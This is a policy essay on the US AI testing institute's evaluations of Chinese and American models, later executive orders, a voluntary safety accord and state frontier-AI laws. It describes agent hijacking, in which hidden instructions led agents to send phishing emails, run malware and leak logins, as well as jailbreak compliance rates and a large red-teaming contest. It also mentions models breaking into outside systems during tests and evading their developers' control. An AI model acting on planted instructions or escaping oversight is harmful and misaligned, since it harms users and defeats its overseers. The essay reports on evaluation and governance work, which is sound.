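CAISI's first large evaluation under its new name, published on September 30, 2025, covered DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, including some that were public and others that it had built with universities and federal agencies.

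A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. Agent hijacking targets AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details.

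| Measure | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | Best model: V3.1 | Best model solved over 20 percent more tasks |
| Following an attacker's hidden instructions | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to do so, on average | Baseline |
| Answering overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94 percent (R1-0528) | 8 percent |
| Repeating false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | Baseline |
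| Cost of similar performance | Best model: V3.1 | One model cost 35 percent less on average |

The cyber and jailbreak results fit the misuse framing, since they measure what a model can do for an attacker and how easily the attacker can get it to comply. The count of party narratives fits none of the five framings, though disinformation is the closest. CAISI measured political content again in November 2025, in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST reported that the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

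CAISI does not seem to have turned from testing to promotion, although Commerce Secretary Lutnick greeted its earlier DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates". In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published its next DeepSeek evaluation, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly.

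CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from exam scoring. The method assigns each model a capability and each task a difficulty, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between them. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points of capability roughly triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are more than twelve times DeepSeek V4's.

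V4 was about two months behind the leading American models by DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind by CAISI's. It came close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science, but solved only 32 percent of a set of hard hacking challenges, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5, and did much worse on a software test that CAISI had kept private. But CAISI also found that V4 cost less to run than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

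In the summer of 2026, CAISI evaluated two newer open-weight models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21 percent of the possible milestones, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI also used ten such tasks to test GLM-5.2's safeguards, and the model never refused.

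CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. These results are weak evidence of whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon, because CAISI scored willingness and detail but not accuracy. Safeguards on an open-weight model also offer limited protection, since people who run their own copy can remove them.

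The second model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI tested with Britain's AI Security Institute. The main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take it over, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to break into.

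Both evaluations fit the misuse framing almost as it stood in 2023, since the JavaScript benchmark measures the automated exploitation that Biden's order had named. The Kimi K3 test also nearly fit the framing of testing before release. Moonshot had put the model online on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two institutes had no power to delay Moonshot, but they published their results on July 23, which gave anyone deciding whether to prepare for the release of the weights four days' warning.

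### The security of AI agents

The institute began studying agent hijacking before "safety" was removed from its name. NIST describes tests in which the institute's staff attacked agents running on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, in simulated workplaces, banks and travel services. CAISI has since expanded this work. It joined the British institute, several AI developers and the security company Gray Swan in analyzing a public contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack 13 leading models.

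CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the contestants made more than 250,000 attack attempts and succeeded against every model at least once. Some models failed far more often than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on a well-defended model also tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A tester can therefore learn most by attacking the most robust model available.

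This work does not clearly belong to one framing. A hijacked agent acts against its user's intentions, which resembles loss of control, but it does so because an outsider planted the instructions. In Deborah Stone's terms, that makes it a story of intentional cause, and the remedy is the one security engineers would use for any software. Working on agent security let CAISI study AI systems that disobey their users without asking whether a model might do so unprompted. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no test of whether a model deceives its overseers or copies itself, two of the dangers named in Biden's order.

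### More companies, on new terms

At the end of 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had testing agreements with the institute. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the earlier agreements were renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, but does not specify which terms changed.

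According to the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That count is the best public measure of how much testing it did. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Biden's definition had likewise covered models regardless of their safeguards. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part.

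The framing of testing before release gained support. More companies took part in testing than under Biden, and a Republican administration had now endorsed it. Participation remained voluntary, though, and most of the results stayed private. CAISI's reports on Chinese models included scores for American models mainly for comparison.

Later that month, the Department of Commerce removed without explanation the part of its website that described the new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

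### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Department of Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but he was out within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the administration asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the government over military use of its models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's milder account, which is that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it settled on someone else.

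The director's job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had also held posts at the Office of Naval Research and worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). He resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

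Neither departure is good evidence that the administration had turned against testing for severe risks. If the Post was right, the objection to Burns was about his former employer, and Fall's background was in national security science. But changing leaders this often does real harm to a small technical office, whatever the reasons.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order on testing. CAISI would continue evaluating models internally. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction, which came amid worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos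 could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

There is a reasonable case for secrecy here. A public table showing which models build working attacks, and which never refuse to try, helps defenders, but it also helps criminals choose a tool. The new order assigned the measurement of cyber capability to a classified process, which suggests the administration took this argument seriously.

CAISI's next publications do not fit that explanation very well. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports both appeared in July, after the reported instruction, and both describe how well a freely available Chinese model attacks software and how little its safeguards interfere. The results that disappeared were on propaganda and censorship, which would not help hackers. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, raised this with Lutnick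 on August 13. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the Action Plan had told CAISI to test Chinese models for party talking points and, where appropriate, to publish what it found. He asked whether CAISI still would, why the White House had reportedly forced out both Burns and Fall, and why CAISI had removed the documents on its agreements.

Republicans were uneasy too. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked the White House to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that public evaluations would help the United States compete with China, because they help American companies build better models and avoid unsafe Chinese ones. On August 4, five Senate Democrats complained about the government's opaque standards for judging a model's risk (Office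 of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). So the institute still had defenders in both parties, and few of them needed to share AI safety researchers' worries to want its reports.

### Money and the move to the White House

The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, the Associated Press reported on November 8 in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer had put the 2026 figure at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It also reported that the British institute has more than three times the staff. The gap shows in the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, which credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities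 and the US institute with none.

Members of Congress have proposed more funding. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which went before the House Science Committee in late June, would raise the institute's budget to $20 million. It would also write the institute's duties into law, which matters more for its survival than the money because an administration could no longer abolish those duties on its own.

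By October the institute had its second new name in sixteen months, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, so the name isn't evidence of a new interest in machines that surpass people. More importantly, the renaming came with an administration plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a story in The Information. The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Department of Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office.

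Critics see a loss of independence and fear that political staff could soften or bury findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons to please the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

Some evidence supports the hopeful reading. CAISI had little influence where it was. Transformer found that it played only a peripheral part when the government decided that summer to restrict Anthropic's newest models and delay OpenAI's, even though its staff had apparently tested Anthropic's. Closeness to power also doesn't have to ruin a testing body. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from Britain's signals intelligence agency.

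But the institute already had little of the independence that critics want to protect. If the reports are right, the White House had removed one director and halted most publication while the institute still answered to Commerce. By November the move had brought neither a permanent director nor any announced increase in funding. This evidence favors the critics, though it comes partly from anonymous sources and the arrangement was only weeks old.

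### A framing that outsiders cannot see

Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as before. Its head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. If that remains true, the misuse framing has survived in the institute's daily work. Federal employees test the most capable models, often before release, for the dangers that Biden's drafters described.

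People outside CAISI can no longer check its work. Khanna was able to notice the missing censorship results only because CAISI had published such results before. If the staff now dropped their biology tests or began testing for deception, outsiders would have no series of reports to compare. Developers' claims, such as DeepSeek's about V4, would also face less scrutiny.

The 2023 definition of a dangerous model could spread within months because its supporters had published it, whereas the current federal definition remains unpublished. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished in September. Later that autumn, officials refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump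 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. A state legislator who wanted to use a federal definition of a dangerous model in late 2026 would have had to use the one in the order that Trump revoked.

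## Why did the White House return to testing models before release in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model called Mythos and limited who could use it because it was so good at hacking. Less than two months later, Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government examine such models before release. The order endorsed a kind of testing that CAISI had been doing all along, although the White House had spent much of 2025 attacking the policy that first encouraged it.

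### Mythos and the suspension

A model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them can help the software's maintainers make repairs, but it can also help criminals and foreign spies break in. A developer can reduce this danger by giving defenders access first. In CAISI's later tests on Chrome's JavaScript software, the preview version of Mythos did clearly better than the other models.

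Mythos also met Commerce Secretary Lutnick's standard of a "demonstrable" risk. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* could only predict that a model would have unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities, but by April 2026 Anthropic had built one and was restricting it. The restriction meant giving up sales, which cost Anthropic more than a warning about future risks would have, though it also advertised how capable the model was.

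Anthropic made that decision itself, but the government later compelled the company to act. In a July report on the new order, the Congressional Research Service mentioned in passing that the administration had also taken other approaches, such as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The report does not name the model, date the suspension or give its legal basis. The suspension may be one of the restrictions on Anthropic's newest models that Transformer reported that summer.

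The administration had condemned Executive Order 14110 as the start of onerous regulation, but it then made a company suspend access to one of its models. That was a stronger measure than anything in the order, which gave no official the power to stop a release.

Executive Order 14409, the order that followed, does not mention Mythos, and the administration was working on related policies before April. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places the order in a series of steps that includes the Action Plan of July 2025 and a National Cyber Strategy of March 2026. The Action Plan had recommended testing frontier models for cyber and weapons risks. Mythos therefore probably explains the order's timing and its focus on hacking better than it explains where the idea of testing came from.

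### The draft that Trump rejected

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR compared that draft with the final order and found two notable differences.

The larger one was the time allowed for examining a model. The draft would have given the government access for up to 90 days before the developer shared the model with selected partners, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days. The final order allows up to 30. CAISI had estimated in May that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, so a 90-day review would have used up more than a third of that lead, and a 30-day review about an eighth.

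The other difference was that the draft had the agencies consult the director of NIST, whereas the final order has them consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought the two versions were otherwise practically the same, so Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war". He added that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. Trump signed the revised order in private. If Cooksey is right, opponents of testing inside Trump's circle could stop a signing ceremony but not the policy.

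### What the order does

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Its first section credits him with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers, but the next paragraph says that advanced AI capabilities "also introduce new national security considerations", which require agencies to act together.

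The second section is about defense and takes up more of the order than model testing does. Most of its deadlines were 30 days away:

- The officials responsible for national security and military computer systems were to give priority to defending them.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, was to issue binding directives on the defense of civilian federal systems. It was also to help states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get better tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.
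- The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and willing companies. It would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they were real and help distribute the repairs.

The clearinghouse addresses a practical problem with models like Mythos. If several companies and agencies scan the same software, they may report the same flaws many times and overwhelm the people who have to fix them. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

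The third section covers model testing. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, consulting White House officials and the Department of Commerce. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

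The same agencies were to design a voluntary framework with developers. In outline, it works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
2. If the model does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidential information and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model next.
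4. The developer releases the model more widely, if it wants to.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. Biden's order did not include a trusted-partner release, but this sequence assumes that a developer will release a dangerous model in stages, as Anthropic had begun to do with Mythos.

The section's final clause states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This reassured companies, but it does not ban such requirements, and a later section preserves every agency's existing legal authority. The order therefore does not prevent an agency from restricting a model under another law, so the suspension of Anthropic's model did not necessarily conflict with it.

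The fourth section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. It covers criminals who use AI agents to steal data, but not agents that break into systems on their own initiative, which became a public worry later that summer.

### Comparison with Biden's order

| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
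|---|---|---|
| Models | "Dual-use foundation models" | "Covered frontier models" |
| Harm | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Cyberattack |
| Measure | Ability at dangerous tasks, with 10^26 operations as an interim test for reporting | Classified benchmark of cyber capability |
| Lead agency | Department of Commerce | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA's director designating models |
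| Publicity | Public definition, confidential company reports | Classified benchmark and threshold |
| Binding force | Developers must report | Developers may take part |

The new order revived, under a different name, the idea in Biden's order that a small class of very capable general models needs special attention from the government before release. The Congressional Research Service compared the new category to dual-use technologies such as sensors and lasers, and Biden's order had used the term "dual-use" in the name of its own category.

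The new order narrowed the list of harms to one, hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the new threshold. The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although the Action Plan had listed them less than a year earlier and CAISI's agreements of May 2026 still covered national security testing more generally. It also does not mention models that evade their overseers, though Trump asked for AI systems that are "steerable, and controllable" in a national security memorandum he signed three days later.

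The change of measure is smaller than it looks, because Biden's definition also depended on what a model could do and used 10^26 operations only as a stopgap. The NSA avoids the prediction problem that had deterred Anderljung and colleagues from a capability rule, because it measures a model that already exists, at least in part. Its threshold also doesn't go out of date as algorithms improve.

But the new framework depends on someone running a capability test, and a developer that never approaches the government may never learn that its model crosses the threshold. Biden's reporting duty, by contrast, applied as soon as a company planned a large enough model. Keeping the threshold secret and making participation voluntary weakens the framework much more than either would alone.

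The Congressional Research Service also noted this gap, warning that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It added that a successful program would make federal systems an attractive target for spies, because they would hold sensitive details about many advanced models. Companies that took part might gain closer cooperation with defense agencies but face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. Biden's order had made reporting red-team results compulsory.

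The lead agencies changed as well. Commerce, which had run both the survey of developers and the AI Safety Institute, now had only a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI, whose testers had more experience with unreleased commercial models than almost anyone else in government. The new arrangement suits a problem that officials see mainly as cyber warfare, but it may suit other problems less well, since the NSA has little reason to be expert in biology.

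The Congressional Research Service found that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's, but that the focus had shifted from AI safety to AI security. It gave building human values into AI as an example of safety, and protecting AI from outside attack as an example of security. The two texts confirm the resemblance. The new order also no longer mentions models that evade human control, which supports the finding of a shift, but the Service exaggerates the contrast. Much of Biden's definition already concerned hostile people using AI, and the new order focuses at least as much on attackers who use AI models as on attackers who steal or corrupt them.

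### The secret framework

The White House finished the unpublished framework close to its August deadline. Early that month, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, though many of its details were confidential.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. According to The Information, the nonprofit had reached an agreement with the government in September, before the Office of the National Cyber Director sent its letter of refusal.

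If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and hostile governments would learn which attacks American officials fear most. These reasons for secrecy apply much less to the framework's rules for taking part or its criteria for choosing trusted partners. A hospital chain or bank that wants early access to a model that can find weaknesses in its systems has no published standard to meet, and a company that the government turns down cannot easily show that it should have been chosen.

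Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticized both parts of the process in October, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Liu proposed putting outside assessors from federally funded research centers between the developers and the agencies. These centers are private or university-run organizations that work mainly for the government. Liu's examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

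These centers already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and experience in cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would judge. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services after an outside assessment. Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. She acknowledged that another layer of review would take time and money but thought both manageable.

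The proposal would protect the process against technical errors and developers' influence. It would protect less against political influence, because the research centers depend on federal agencies for most of their work. If the White House wanted to suppress an inconvenient result, an assessor on a Pentagon contract would find it hard to object.

### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The instruction covers websites, reports, letters and policy documents, but existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

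The order uses the phrase differently from AI researchers. It borrows the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey describes the immediate change as "linguistic, not a wholesale rewrite" of the law.

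That could change, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and any changes to the definition of AI. Wiley expected the proposal to build on a speech Kratsios gave to the United Nations Security Council six days before the order. In the speech, he opposed new international bodies that might hold back innovation and drew attention to American work on testing models.

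Ten weeks later, federal agencies were using the new term inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that used both terms and an Energy Department announcement in which six of the 12 projects listed still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Trump called people who did so "the enemy".

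This is nearly the reverse of what happened to CAISI in 2025, when the Department of Commerce dropped the word "safety" but kept most of the testing. This time, the White House adopted one of the safety movement's most alarming words without its warning of danger. The reason given in the order is the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". Trump came closer to the older meaning in early December, when he remarked that AI "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", but no policy followed from the remark.

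The new term may also make the law harder to discuss. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, by which he meant machines far more capable than people. Under the federal definition, his ban would also apply to spam filters.

### The accord of September 29

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. The meeting followed a run of incidents in which AI companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests. Trump published the accord, which is voluntary, on Truth Social, his social network. The voluntary framework for testing was not public.

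The accord asks companies to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
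2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also judges whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are dealt with.

This structure closely resembles the way large companies check their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But an accountant checks a company's books against public accounting standards and faces legal penalties for fraud, while the accord sets no detailed standard for a safe model and contains no penalties. The companies only agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

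Five of the six signatories had made similar promises to Biden in 2023. Nvidia, one of the five, joined in the second round, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The accord goes further than those promises in some respects, since it involves company boards and covers monitoring throughout training and use. But none of its four layers gives the government access to a model. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

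Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but participants disagreed about how much it settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Sacks treated the job as done, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic stressed that the accord was only "a start". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) recorded Mark Zuckerberg of Meta using the same words. Either view fits the accord's text, which says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

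Alex Pascal, an outside critic who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Legislation looked unlikely. Trump still opposed it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

### The task force and its deadlines

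A new Super Intelligence task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, took charge of the next steps. It adopted its charter on October 15 and had 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the report will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use applications", and "model control and accountability".

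This list is much closer to Biden's definition of a dangerous model than Executive Order 14409 is. The task force included a version of all three dangers in that definition and used the word "dual-use". Requesting a report doesn't commit anyone to a policy, and the advisers may find little to worry about. But the White House was again asking about nearly the full set of severe risks within five months of an order that dealt only with hacking.

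On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the boards is softer. Companies "will aim to have" an independent committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story.

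The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply, and they will write those standards themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

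## How much of the old definition is in the California, New York and Illinois laws?

State legislators were working on the dangers of very large AI models before Trump revoked Biden's order, and they continued afterwards. By July 2026 three states had passed laws on frontier models, which a president cannot revoke by executive order. The laws use the compute threshold from Biden's order and cover the same three dangers, but they define each danger differently. They also replace the order's reports to the federal government with documents that developers write and publish.

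### California's two attempts

In 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. A State Assembly committee analysis described its targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which would cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Anderljung and colleagues had estimated about the same cost for 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to set up safety programs before training began. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), they would also have needed safety tests, annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down promptly.

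The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom, a Democrat, was therefore disputing the first of the five framings while Biden's order was still in force.

Newsom then asked a working group to propose something better. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy on June 17, 2025. The report recommended "trust, but verify", in which companies design their own precautions and the government gets ways to check them. According to Senator Scott Wiener's press release, *Senator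 Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the report also found that the evidence on CBRN weapons and loss of control had grown since the group's March draft. Two weeks before the report came out, Lutnick had left loss of control off his list of CAISI's tasks.

Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, which until July 2025 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In his press release, he presented the new duties as codifying promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, and linked to the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. A floor analysis from the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

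An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill dropped the shutdown requirement. One draft still included annual outside audits, but the final law has none. According to another California State Assembly analysis, the audits would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

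Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after his veto. The law still singles out the largest models, so he accepted the framing he had criticized in 2024 once it carried lighter duties. His signing statement described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished. This version was much stricter than SB 53:

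- It prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that DLA Piper (2025) expected an amendment to remove.
- It required an annual outside audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.
- Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

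Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the entire original article with a text based on California's. It dropped the ban and the audit and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

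The findings at the start of New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) plainly copy California's. They praise the state's "remarkable public and private universities" in the same words California used about its own, and they also list wildfire forecasting among AI's benefits. California's findings warn of catastrophic risks "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". New York's drafters ended that sentence at "catastrophic risks" but kept all three dangers in the legal definition further down.

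Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using "the same core regulatory template". Illinois restored the annual audit, which had failed in SB 1047, the draft of SB 53 and the original RAISE Act. Dougherty (2026) reported that state lawmakers estimated the three states made up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market.

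### What the statutes define

The New York and Illinois laws use the same central definitions as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), apart from trivial differences in wording.

A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

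A **large frontier developer** is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public and from lawful federal government activity.

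A **critical safety incident** is any of four events:

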